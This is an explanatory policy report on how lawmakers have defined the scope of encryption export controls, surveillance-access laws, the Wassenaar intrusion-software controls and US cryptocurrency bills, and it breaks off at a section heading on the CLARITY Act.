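The Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 workstations that together tested around 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, testing every 40-bit key takes 11 hours. Testing every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, about 82 years, so the new limit looked like a large concession.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a key for DES, the standard 56-bit cipher, with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine's chips did nothing but test DES keys, and together they tested about 90 billion a second. At that rate the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in nine days, and it found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken about six and a half years.

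Experts had expected the 56-bit limit to become outdated. In January 1996 seven cryptographers, among them Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, so keys need one more bit every 18 months to stay equally secure, or about 14 bits over 20 years. A fixed limit on key length therefore allows less protection over time, and compute thresholds for AI models have a version of this problem.

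The demonstrations did not settle the policy argument, because no key length could satisfy both businesses, which needed keys too long for anyone to search, and the government, which wanted to be able to search them. Justice Department officials pointed out that the volunteers of 1997 had needed thousands of computers and several months to read a single message, which would be useless to police in a kidnapping. The EFF built its machine partly to answer this claim, but 56 hours per key was still slow for an agency that wanted to read thousands of messages a day.

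Two months after the EFF's result, the White House announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put this into effect in December. That month, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This loosened American practice but tightened the rules in countries that had allowed exports of mass-market software with encryption of any strength. The members dropped the mass-market limit two years later.

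The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) largely replaced the key-length threshold with rules based on how a product was sold and who was buying it. After a one-time technical review, companies could export retail products of any key length to almost any customer, including foreign governments, except in a few embargoed countries. Non-retail products could go to private customers, but sales to many government buyers still required a licence. The new criteria were vaguer than "56 bits", and officials had to decide, for example, whether a product needed so much supplier support that it was not really retail.

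In 2015, Commerce's regulations still required a review of mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. That year, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted "export-grade" encryption from the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using it. The weak keys in that attack were 512-bit RSA keys. An attacker breaks RSA by factoring a large number instead of trying every key, so 512 bits of RSA gave far less protection than 128 bits of an ordinary cipher, and a key-length limit means little unless it also names the kind of cipher.

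### The SAFE Act bills

While the Commerce Department was raising its limit, some members of Congress wanted to remove it. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, H.R. 695, would have exempted "generally available" software, whatever its key length. The bill went to five House committees in 1997. The Judiciary and International Relations committees approved versions close to the original. In September the National Security Committee replaced the export provisions with a limit on encryption strength that the president would set, and the Intelligence Committee rewrote the bill to require police access even to products sold inside the United States. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar access requirement by 35 votes to 16. The House leadership had five versions of the bill, some of which would have done the opposite of what Goodlatte intended,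 and never scheduled a vote.

A rival Senate bill by John McCain and Bob Kerrey would have written the 56-bit limit into law and allowed longer keys only with key recovery. It also failed. Goodlatte tried again in 1999 with H.R. 850, which more than 250 of the 435 House members co-sponsored. Committees again split over it, and in September the White House announced the looser export rules that took effect the following January. The sponsors then had little reason to press for a vote.

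Committees repeatedly changed the text, which is good evidence that the scope mattered to legislators. But the dispute was over policy, because the committees understood what each version of the definition would allow and rewrote it to get different results. The cracked keys were also only one possible cause of the eventual change in the rules. Software companies were losing foreign sales, other countries were relaxing their own controls, and the administration faced a House majority for Goodlatte's bill and a defeat in court.

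### Is source code speech?

The court cases concerned a different part of the definition, the word "software". Encryption software includes source code, the text that programmers write. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a printed book on cryptography without a licence but needed one to export the book's source code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe exploited this difference by scanning printed volumes of the source code of PGP, a strong encryption program, and rebuilding the program.

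Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method he had written, called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish source code was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. President Clinton tried to pre-empt this argument with a 1996 order declaring that the government controlled encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it conveyed. The district judge ruled for Bernstein under both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one.

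On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit (1999) granted the government's request for a rehearing before a larger, "en banc" panel and withdrew the May 1999 opinion. The larger panel never decided the case. After the January 2000 rule, the case returned to the district court, which later dismissed it. The May opinion is therefore not a precedent, although people still cite it as one, and no appellate ruling in Bernstein's case establishes that source code is speech.

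The surviving appellate ruling came in a case from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A district judge held that source code was mainly functional and fell outside the First Amendment. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the controls, since the government may regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough. Instead, it sent the case back for review under the new rules, which already let people post publicly available source code if they notified the government of its web address. The litigation probably helped narrow the definition, but the government made the change before any final judgment forced it to.

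### "Intrusion software"

The Wassenaar members faced a harder problem of definition in 2013, when they decided to control hacking tools. No unit measures how dangerous such a tool is, so they had to describe what it does. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the decision to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using software from Western companies to spy on dissidents. Britain and France proposed the new controls.

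The control worked in two steps, as Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”*, explained. The first step defined "intrusion software" as software built or altered to escape the notice of monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to get past a computer's protections. It also had to do one of two things:

- extract data from a device, or modify the data on it; or
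- change the normal course of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The second step controlled products specially made to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) required to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself. The aim was to control the console a police force uses to run its spyware, but not the code on the victim's phone, which the victim would otherwise "export" by crossing a border. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the encryption controls have the same structure, since they cover items designed to use cryptography but do not cover encryption as such.

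But defenders use the same techniques. Researchers prove that a program has a security flaw by writing an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to break in. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015) that researchers cannot claim a flaw exists without a working exploit. Companies also buy penetration-testing products to attack their own networks and find weak points.

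The US proposal of May 2015 gave grounds for these fears. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the Commerce Department's export office was now called, expressly included penetration-testing products and unpublished research on security flaws. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, removed nearly all the usual exceptions, and set a presumption of refusal for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

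Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes an exploit for it. The exploit is intrusion software because it gets past the router's protections and makes the router run her commands. Her unpublished notes on how to build it are technology for developing intrusion software. On a plain reading of the proposal, she would have needed a licence before emailing those notes to the company so that it could fix the router.

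The bureau received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) expected to need "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licences, because the rule might cover its emails and bug-tracking systems. Errata Security's *My BIS/Wassenaar comment* (2015) expressed fear that the rule covered even the developer's DNS server, a program that looks up internet addresses and has nothing to do with security. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), however, maintained that the controls placed no restrictions on research into exploits. The bureau's own guidance offered similar reassurance, but the proposal's description of the "technology" entry suggested the opposite, and companies could hardly rely on an FAQ over the text of a rule.

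The American version was partly to blame. According to EFF (2015), Britain had implemented the same agreement without trying to control exploits. The shared text was also at fault, because "communication with" intrusion software describes much of what security products routinely do.

The bureau did not issue a revised rule. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) recounts that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry in 2016 that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would seek changes to them. The other members refused narrower wording that December but accepted it a year later.

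| Part of the control | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "intrusion software" | Software that evades or defeats protections and performs a listed function | Unchanged |
| Products for using it | "operation ... of, or communication with" | "command and control" |
| Software updates | No exception | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises them and they do not install a controlled product or intrusion software |
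| Technology for developing it | Covered | Covered, except for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

"Command and control" is the security industry's term for directing machines that an attacker has broken into. An antivirus product that exchanges data with malware to study it might be "communicating" with the malware, but does not command it. The update exception helped products that have to change the programs on a customer's machine. Vulnerability disclosure means sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it so that it gets fixed, so the Boston researcher can now send her notes to the router company without a licence.

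The negotiators answered the objection by adding conditions about purpose, authorisation and the recipient, which turned a capability-based control partly into a use-based one. They found no technical difference between an attacker's exploit and a defender's, perhaps because there is none. The new text has the weakness of a use-based definition, because whether it covers a set of notes depends on who receives them. If the researcher sends her notes to a friend in Germany who only studies routers, the exclusion does not apply and she has to look for another exception.

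The dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software, unlike the one over key length, arose mainly from faulty drafting. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a legal blog, that they had meant to curb trade in commercial surveillance systems, not to control exploits that researchers use. Critics shared that goal, and in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) proposed alternative wording that they believed would still protect dissidents.

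The members added internet surveillance systems to the list in the same year. The definition is narrow, covering only products that analyse, extract and index traffic on a national-scale network and are also designed to search for particular people and map their relationships. This entry was in the same 2015 proposal but drew far fewer comments, though that may be partly because fewer companies make such products.

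The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) finally put the revised control into American law. The interim rule drew 12 comments and took effect in March 2022. The new wording does not explain the whole difference in reception, because the bureau had also eased the duties. A new licence exception allows most exports without an application. Its restrictions mainly cover government customers in listed countries, private customers in a smaller group of countries such as China, and anyone the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without permission. The bureau expected about 170 new licence applications a year nationwide.

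Some researchers still thought the exclusions were too narrow, since they often share information about attacks without having a particular flaw to fix. The bureau replied that most of this sharing was outside the control and kept the text. It also closed a gap between the two sets of rules (Federal Register, 2022). Products with encryption features could fall under the older encryption controls, whose licence exception did not exclude customers who planned to break into other people's systems. An exporter might therefore have avoided the newer rules' restriction on such customers by adding encryption to a hacking tool, so the bureau added the same restriction to the encryption exception.

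## Writing limits and exemptions: laws on access to encrypted communications

The key-length limits applied to what companies sold abroad, but police and intelligence agencies also wanted laws that would make communications companies help them read messages at home. Legislators usually start with a broad duty to help and then exempt certain companies or services, or encryption itself. The exemption can win enough votes to pass the bill, but most of the hard cases then depend on it, so people keep arguing about it for years.

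### CALEA: telephone companies in, information services out

In 1992 the FBI, worried that digital telephone networks would block court-approved wiretaps, proposed requiring nearly every provider of electronic communications to keep wiretaps workable. No member of Congress would sponsor the proposal. Two years later Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards sponsored a narrower bill, which became the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA.

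CALEA puts the duty on a "telecommunications carrier", meaning a business that transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire". In 1994 that meant telephone companies. The act excludes businesses "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", which include electronic messaging and the retrieval of stored information. The House Judiciary Committee's report listed internet service providers among the excluded businesses. In *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General singled out two of eight definitions, "telecommunications carrier" and "information services", as the subject of much dispute.

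Under a separate provision, a carrier must decrypt a customer's message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and also "possesses the information necessary to decrypt" it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the carrier does not meet the second condition. Congress wrote the provision long before most people had such encryption on their phones, and it still works because it depends on who holds the key rather than on any technique or key length.

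The four checks suggest that the narrower scope did much to get CALEA passed. The text changed between 1992 and 1994, the committee explained the narrowing in its report, and the narrow bill passed after the broad one had failed to find a sponsor. But the narrower scope was not the only reason, because Congress also authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers, which met the telephone companies' main objection.

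The exclusion became harder to maintain when people stopped dialling into the internet over telephone lines. Congress had delegated part of the definition to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, which could treat another service as a carrier if it had replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it was in the public interest. In 2004 the Justice Department asked the FCC to extend the act to the internet, and in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect with ordinary telephone numbers.

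CALEA's exclusion of "information services" made it awkward for the FCC to apply the law to broadband, because the agency had already classified cable broadband as an information service under a 1996 telecommunications law with a nearly identical definition. The FCC answered that broadband combines a transmission line with services that run over it, such as email. In 1994 a telephone company had supplied the line, so CALEA covered it and excluded only the services. The FCC argued that excluding all of broadband would remove the line from the law merely because customers had switched to a faster one.

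Universities and other opponents, who feared the cost of rebuilding their networks, replied that Congress had excluded internet providers and that only Congress could change that. In June 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC by two votes to one. Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented, had called the government's argument "gobbledygook" at the hearing. The committee report supports Edwards, but the word "insofar" partly supports the FCC because it allows one company to be a carrier for part of its business. As a result, the same broadband connection was an information service under one federal law and partly a telecommunications service under another.

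### Burr-Feinstein: a duty without the exemption

Messaging apps that bypass the telephone network remained outside CALEA. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case in March after getting into the phone with outside help. In April Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a discussion draft of a bill that would have reversed CALEA's approach to encryption.

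Under the *Compliance with Court Orders Act of 2016*, a "covered entity" that received a court order would have had to hand over data in an "intelligible" format or give the technical help needed to obtain it. The bill defined both terms very broadly. Covered entities included makers of devices and software and "any person who provides a product or method to facilitate a communication", which would cover a student who posts a free chat program as well as Apple. Data was intelligible if it had never been "encrypted, enciphered, encoded, modulated, or obfuscated", or if somebody had restored it to its original form. Almost all digital data is encoded in some way, so a literal reading would extend the requirement well beyond encrypted data, to things like compressed files.

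The draft included limits. A company would have been responsible only for data that its own products, or someone acting for it, had made unintelligible. The government would have reimbursed reasonable costs, according to *Senators Release Encryption Bill Draft* by NPSTC, a US public-safety communications body. The draft gave officials no power to require or prohibit a specific design. The sponsors considered this modest. "No entity or individual is above the law," Feinstein said in a statement published by Lawfare, a national-security law site.

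Opponents thought the limit on design was meaningless. A critic in Next TV's *Draft Bill Would Compel Decryption on Court Order* pointed out that WhatsApp could not have complied without changing its system, which created a "legal paradox". The critic had a point, because a law that requires a result but leaves the method to the company offers a real choice only if several methods exist. A company whose users alone held the keys would have had to abandon that design. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected within a day in *Draft Feinstein-Burr Anti-Encryption Bill Would Seriously Harm Security, Speech, and Innovation Online* (2016) that the bill would do little to help the police.

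Burr and Feinstein never introduced the bill. Just Security reported that their offices circulated changes later that year, which narrowed the set of products for which a company would have been responsible. These changes satisfy the first check, but the other three suggest that something other than the definitions stopped the bill. No committee voted, so nobody with the power to decide gave the wording as a reason. The White House declined to back the draft, Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, and the FBI no longer needed Apple's help. Any of these might have been enough to stop the bill in an election year.

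A later bill is the best evidence that better drafting of "covered entity" could not settle whether companies should be allowed to sell encryption that they cannot undo. The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which three Republican senators introduced in June 2020, put its standing duties on device makers that sold more than a million devices a year in the United States and on services with more than a million monthly users there. Those thresholds exempted small developers, such as a student with a chat program, but the bill still did not advance.

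### Australia: "systemic weakness"

The Australian government got Parliament to pass the Assistance and Access Act on 6 December 2018 by promising that it would not weaken everyone's security. The Act lets agencies ask communications providers for voluntary help, order them to give help they can already give, or order them to build a new capability. No request or order may have the effect of making a provider build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a form of electronic protection.

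The government's September bill defined neither term, although the whole safeguard depended on them. A parliamentary committee recommended a definition on 5 December, and the next morning the government introduced 173 amendments, which included one. It defined a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology", but excluded a weakness "selectively introduced to one or more target technologies" connected with a particular person. Another amendment forbade even a targeted weakness if it was likely to jeopardise the security of information that anyone else held.

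The government read the act as allowing an agency to order a phone maker to build a tool that defeats the lock on one suspect's phone, because the weakness would affect only that device. Critics in the technology industry and among cryptographers replied that the tool would work on every phone of that model, so other owners would be safe only as long as nobody stole or reused it. Under the act, such an order's lawfulness depends on whether there is a "material risk" of access by an "unauthorised third party", and reasonable engineers could disagree about that.

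The phrase "whole class of technology" was no clearer, since it could mean all mobile phones or one model running one version of its software. The government explained in a memorandum that it intended the phrase to cover both. That reading strengthens the safeguard, because a weakness in one model would then be systemic, but the act itself does not include the explanation.

The definition helped the bill pass, but the end-of-year deadline probably mattered more. It was the last sitting day of the year, and ministers had warned of attacks over Christmas. The opposition Labor Party dropped its amendments in the Senate, including some to this definition, on the understanding that the government would consider changes in the new year. The bill passed there by 44 votes to 12. The committee had also won other concessions, such as limiting the powers to investigations of more serious crimes. The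 people who decided the vote had asked for the change to the definition, but the deadline alone is enough to explain the result.

James Renwick, the independent monitor who reviews Australia's national-security laws, reported in June 2020. Renwick thought the powers necessary but wanted an independent tribunal with technical advisers, rather than agency heads and the attorney-general, to approve compulsory orders. The monitor also recommended deleting "systemic vulnerability" as redundant, giving examples in the act of what it prohibits, and defining "unauthorised third party". Agencies had so far relied on voluntary requests, so no court had yet had to interpret "systemic weakness". Changing who applies the definition was perhaps the better recommendation, since a vague test matters less when somebody independent applies it.

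### The European Union: which messages may companies search?

The European Commission proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse in May 2022. Its opponents call it "chat control". It would have let authorities order providers to search their services for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them. The Commission did not exempt encrypted services, whose providers could have complied only by checking messages on the user's device, a practice called client-side scanning.

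| Text | Who would search private messages | For what | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Any provider under an order, potentially across all its users | Known images, new images, grooming | Covered |
| Parliament, November 2023 | A provider under a judge's order, for users or groups under reasonable suspicion | Known and new images | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | Providers that choose to | Known images, new images, grooming | No duty to decrypt, and a ban on undermining encryption |
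| Negotiators, June 2026 | Not agreed | Not agreed | Provisionally excluded |

Parliament and the Council protected encryption in different words. Under the Council's text, the regulation shall not "prohibit, make impossible, weaken, circumvent or otherwise undermine" encryption, which leaves room to argue that checking a photograph before the app encrypts it does not circumvent encryption. Parliament excluded messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", and the words "will be" cover the photograph before it is encrypted on the sender's phone.

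Child-protection advocates and several governments wanted a wider scope. One diplomat told Agence Europe that the Council's draft, which left out mandatory searches, "removes most of the added value" of the proposal. Privacy campaigners thought the same draft went too far. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote that it was a "Trojan Horse" that would make voluntary mass scanning permanent.

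Voluntary scanning needs a legal basis because another definition changed. In December 2020 a new telecommunications code widened the term "electronic communications service" to include webmail and messaging apps. This brought them under the EU's ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, so companies that had been scanning for abuse images needed an exception. A temporary regulation gave them one until 3 April 2026.

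The Council wanted to extend that regulation unchanged. Talks failed in March because members of Parliament insisted on amending its scope, as Agence Europe reported. Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The exception lapsed, though some large companies kept scanning. In July Parliament voted on a new version. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes encrypted messages. The Council accepted that amendment two weeks later, and the rules now run until 3 April 2028.

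The measure failed in March and passed in July with a narrower scope, but the voting rules had also changed, so the result on the fourth check is unclear. *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026) records 314 votes to reject the July text and 276 to keep it. Rejection at that stage takes a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so the text passed. The same vote would have defeated it in March. Excluding end-to-end encrypted messages also made little difference to the scanning companies, because they cannot read those messages on their servers.

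The negotiations over the permanent regulation show more clearly what the dispute is about. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content, according to internal documents published on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). This did not produce a law, and at the end of that month they had compromises on almost everything except detection, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). Parliament's negotiators still want searches limited to known images and particular users, with a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for all three categories, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning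 in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

The Council's own lawyers have complicated this policy disagreement with a legal objection. Meister reports that they consider general searches of private communications unlawful even when voluntary. If they are right, an exemption for encryption would not keep a court from striking down the rest of the text.

A leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings this half-year, would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to the German bar association (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter urging the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.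 The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary rules, including Parliament's exclusion of encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

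## Saying who is regulated: cryptocurrency bills in the United States

In the encryption disputes, lawmakers knew which agencies wanted access and argued about which companies had to provide it. American cryptocurrency bills have had to settle both which agency is in charge and who has duties to it.

A cryptocurrency token is a unit of value recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain without a central record-keeper. If a token is a security, like company shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates its sale. If it is a commodity, like wheat, it falls under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a far smaller agency.

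### What makes a token a security

The Securities Act of 1933 includes "investment contract" in its list of securities but does not define the term. The usual definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold narrow strips of a Florida citrus grove, many of them to guests at its own resort hotel. Most buyers also signed a contract, usually for ten years, under which a sister company tended the trees, pooled the fruit and paid each buyer a share of the profits. Howey had not registered any of this with the SEC, and the lower courts treated the deals as only land sales with a management service.

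The Supreme Court looked at the arrangement as a whole. Most of the buyers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about citrus, and a typical plot of about an acre was too small to farm on its own. The Court held that an investment contract exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of others. It wanted "a flexible rather than a static principle", so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing a new kind of deal. Later courts relaxed "solely" and asked whether other people's efforts were the ones that mattered.

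A start-up that sells tokens to pay for a network it has yet to build fits this test well. In 2017 the SEC found that the tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by software, met the test. But the test fits badly once the network works and nobody in particular runs it, because buyers no longer rely on a manager. In Howey, the oranges were easy to distinguish from the deal that counted as a security. Tokens are harder to separate from the deal, since a start-up raises money by selling the same tokens that people later spend on the network.

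In July 2023 a federal judge in New York held that Ripple, a payments company, had sold its XRP token as an investment contract when it sold directly to institutions, but not when it sold to the public through exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether they were buying from Ripple. Less than three weeks later, another judge on the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

The CFTC's claim rests on the Commodity Exchange Act, whose definition of "commodity" covers crops and nearly anything else on which people trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The agency has treated bitcoin as a commodity since 2015. But it mainly supervises futures markets. In the spot market, where people buy and sell the commodity itself, it can pursue fraud and manipulation but cannot make exchanges register or follow its rules. A token that is not a security can therefore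 trade in a market that no federal agency supervises, a gap Congress has been trying to close.

### The "broker" clause of 2021

Congress first defined a category of people in the cryptocurrency business through a tax provision. To help fund the 2021 infrastructure bill, its drafters required cryptocurrency brokers to report their customers' sales to the tax authorities, as stockbrokers do, and expected this to raise about $28 billion over ten years. The bill extended "broker" to anyone who, for payment, regularly provides "any service effectuating transfers of digital assets on behalf of another person".

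This wording clearly covers an exchange that holds customers' tokens. Read literally, it might also cover miners, whose computers check transactions and add them to the ledger for a reward, and validators, who do the same job on networks that require a deposit of tokens ("proof of stake") instead of heavy computation ("proof of work"). Software developers and makers of wallets, the devices or programs that store a user's keys, also worried that it might cover them. None of these people know their users' names, so they could not have filled in the forms.

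Senators who disliked the wording offered two repairs in early August.

| Amendment | Who would be exempt |
|---|---|
| Wyden, Lummis and Toomey | All validators, wallet makers, and developers of tokens and their software |
| Warner and Portman, first version | Proof-of-work miners and wallet makers |

The White House backed the narrower amendment. That amendment would have favoured bitcoin, which uses proof of work, over networks that use proof of stake, although the two methods do the same thing for tax purposes. After several days of complaints, the two sides agreed on a text that exempted wallet makers and people who only validate transactions, by either method.

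The amendment to fix the wording had support from both parties and the Treasury, but by then the time for amendments had passed, so it needed the consent of every senator. On 9 August Richard Shelby of Alabama asked to add $50 billion of military spending to it. Bernie Sanders objected to the military money, and Shelby then blocked the amendment for reasons unrelated to cryptocurrency. The Senate passed the bill the next day with the original wording, the House accepted it unchanged, and it became law in November.

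The Treasury then fixed much of the problem itself. It told senators in early 2022 that it did not intend to cover miners, and its rule of June 2024 applied to exchanges and other businesses that hold or handle customers' tokens. A second rule, in December 2024, went further and covered decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which software on a blockchain matches trades and no company holds the money. This rule treated the operators of websites through which people reach the software as brokers, and would have required them to report sales made from 2027 onward.

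Industry groups sued at once, but Congress acted before the courts did. The House voted for repeal by 292 to 132 and the Senate by 70 to 28 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority. President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. It left the 2021 definition in the tax code, but the act bars the Treasury from issuing a rule that is substantially the same unless Congress passes a new law. Legislators estimated that the repeal would reduce revenue by about $3.9 billion over a decade.

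The dispute began as a drafting problem, since nobody defended taxing miners as brokers, but it became a policy disagreement over the DeFi rule. The Treasury knew exactly whom that rule covered, and a large majority in Congress did not want them covered.

### Testing whether anybody controls a network

The Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21) tried to define when a token would leave the SEC's jurisdiction. The House passed it in May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, but the Senate never voted on it. A token would have gone to the CFTC once its network was working and "decentralized". A network counted as decentralized only if nobody could change it alone and no issuer or affiliated person had owned 20% or more of the tokens during the previous year. Otherwise, most tokens would have stayed with the SEC.

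Its successor, the Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act of 2025, replaced "decentralized" with "mature". According to the text in the Congressional Record's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), a mature blockchain system is one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control". An issuer could certify to the SEC that its network met this standard, and the agency would have had 60 days to reject the certificate. The bill set out criteria for judging it, which the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation* (2025) summarises in part:

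1. The token's value comes substantially from the use and functioning of the network.
2. People can already use the network, for example to send value, run programs or help validate transactions.
3. The source code is public, and nobody can shut particular users out.
4. The network runs on rules written into its code.
5. No person or group can change the network alone, or direct 20% or more of the votes on how it runs.
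6. Nobody has special privileges over the network, apart from narrow ones such as fixing errors.
7. The issuer and its insiders own less than 20% of the tokens in circulation.

The seventh step depends on who counts as an insider. The bill counts founders, executives and anyone who acquires 5% or more of the tokens from the issuer, and calls them affiliated persons. It also counts a wider group of related persons, including promoters, senior employees, advisers and anyone who acquires 1% or more of the tokens from the issuer.

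Suppose a company called Stow Labs builds a network where people rent out spare disk space for payment in a token called the stow. There are 100 million stows.

| Holder | Millions at launch | Millions two years later | Insider under the CLARITY Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stow Labs | 22 | 4 | Yes, as issuer |
| Founder | 4 | 4 | Yes, whatever the amount |
| Venture fund that bought from Stow Labs | 7 | 7 | Yes, above 5% |
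| Trader who bought on an exchange | 0 | 21 | No |
| Everybody else | 67 | 64 | No |

At launch the network fails the ownership step because Stow Labs alone holds 22% of stows. The company may still sell stows to the public without full SEC registration if it sells no more than $75 million worth in 12 months, files an offering statement and keeps reporting. An exchange registered with the CFTC may also list the stow in the meantime. Over two years the company distributes 18 million stows as rewards to people who offer disk space, which brings insiders' holdings down from 33% to 15%. The network then passes the ownership step.

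Stow Labs has also kept an emergency key that lets it rewrite the network's software, so the network fails the fifth step until the company gives up the key. After that, the SEC has little ground to reject the certificate, provided that stows carry no votes.

By then the trader is the largest holder by far, but the CLARITY Act's ownership limit does not count tokens bought from strangers on an exchange. FIT21 did count them, because its definition of an affiliated person, in a marked-up text posted by the House Rules Committee Democrats, covers anyone who owns 5% or more. The trader's 21% would have made the network fail. The older wording was simpler and harder to evade, but it would have let an outsider change a token's regulator by buying a lot of it. The newer wording avoids that problem but misses concentrated ownership that could hurt other holders just as much.

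Companies can design around the 20% ownership cutoff, as they could with the 40-bit limit on encryption keys. But ownership is relevant to the danger, because insiders who hold many tokens can sell them based on news that nobody else has. The CLARITY Act also made less depend on the cutoff. In FIT21, the cutoff determined which agency was in charge. Under the CLARITY Act, a token could be a digital commodity before its network matured, and maturity mostly determined how much the issuer had to disclose.

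The Senate Banking Committee dropped the maturity test. Its bill starts from the "ancillary asset", a token whose value depends on its creators' managerial efforts. This definition is close to the last element of the *Howey* test. The creators must make disclosures for as long as the token's value depends on their efforts. The two approaches can lead to opposite results for the same network.

| Stow network | House test (control) | Senate test (dependence) |
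|---|---|---|
| Insiders own 15%; Stow Labs' engineers still write nearly all the improvements | Mature | Ancillary, so disclosures continue |
| Stow Labs has closed; its founders own 30% | Not mature | Probably no longer ancillary |

The Senate test follows the reason for securities disclosure more closely, since buyers mainly need information from the people whose work will determine whether their investment succeeds. It is also harder to apply, because deciding what counts as "dependence" takes more judgement than counting tokens. The House bill would have partly addressed the same concern by requiring issuers engaged in certain material activities to make disclosures even after their networks matured, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Dusty Johnson (2025).

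Both chambers also returned to the people at the centre of the broker dispute. The House bill defined a "decentralized finance messaging system" as software that lets a user send instructions to an automated trading program, provided that nobody but the user controls the user's money or the trade. It exempted such software from most of the bill's duties, though not from the rules against fraud. The test had changed from "effectuating transfers", which covers anybody who helps with a transfer, to control, which covers only those who could take the user's money. The website operators whom the Treasury had called brokers in December 2024 would mostly have been exempt.

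### Why the CLARITY Act failed in the Senate

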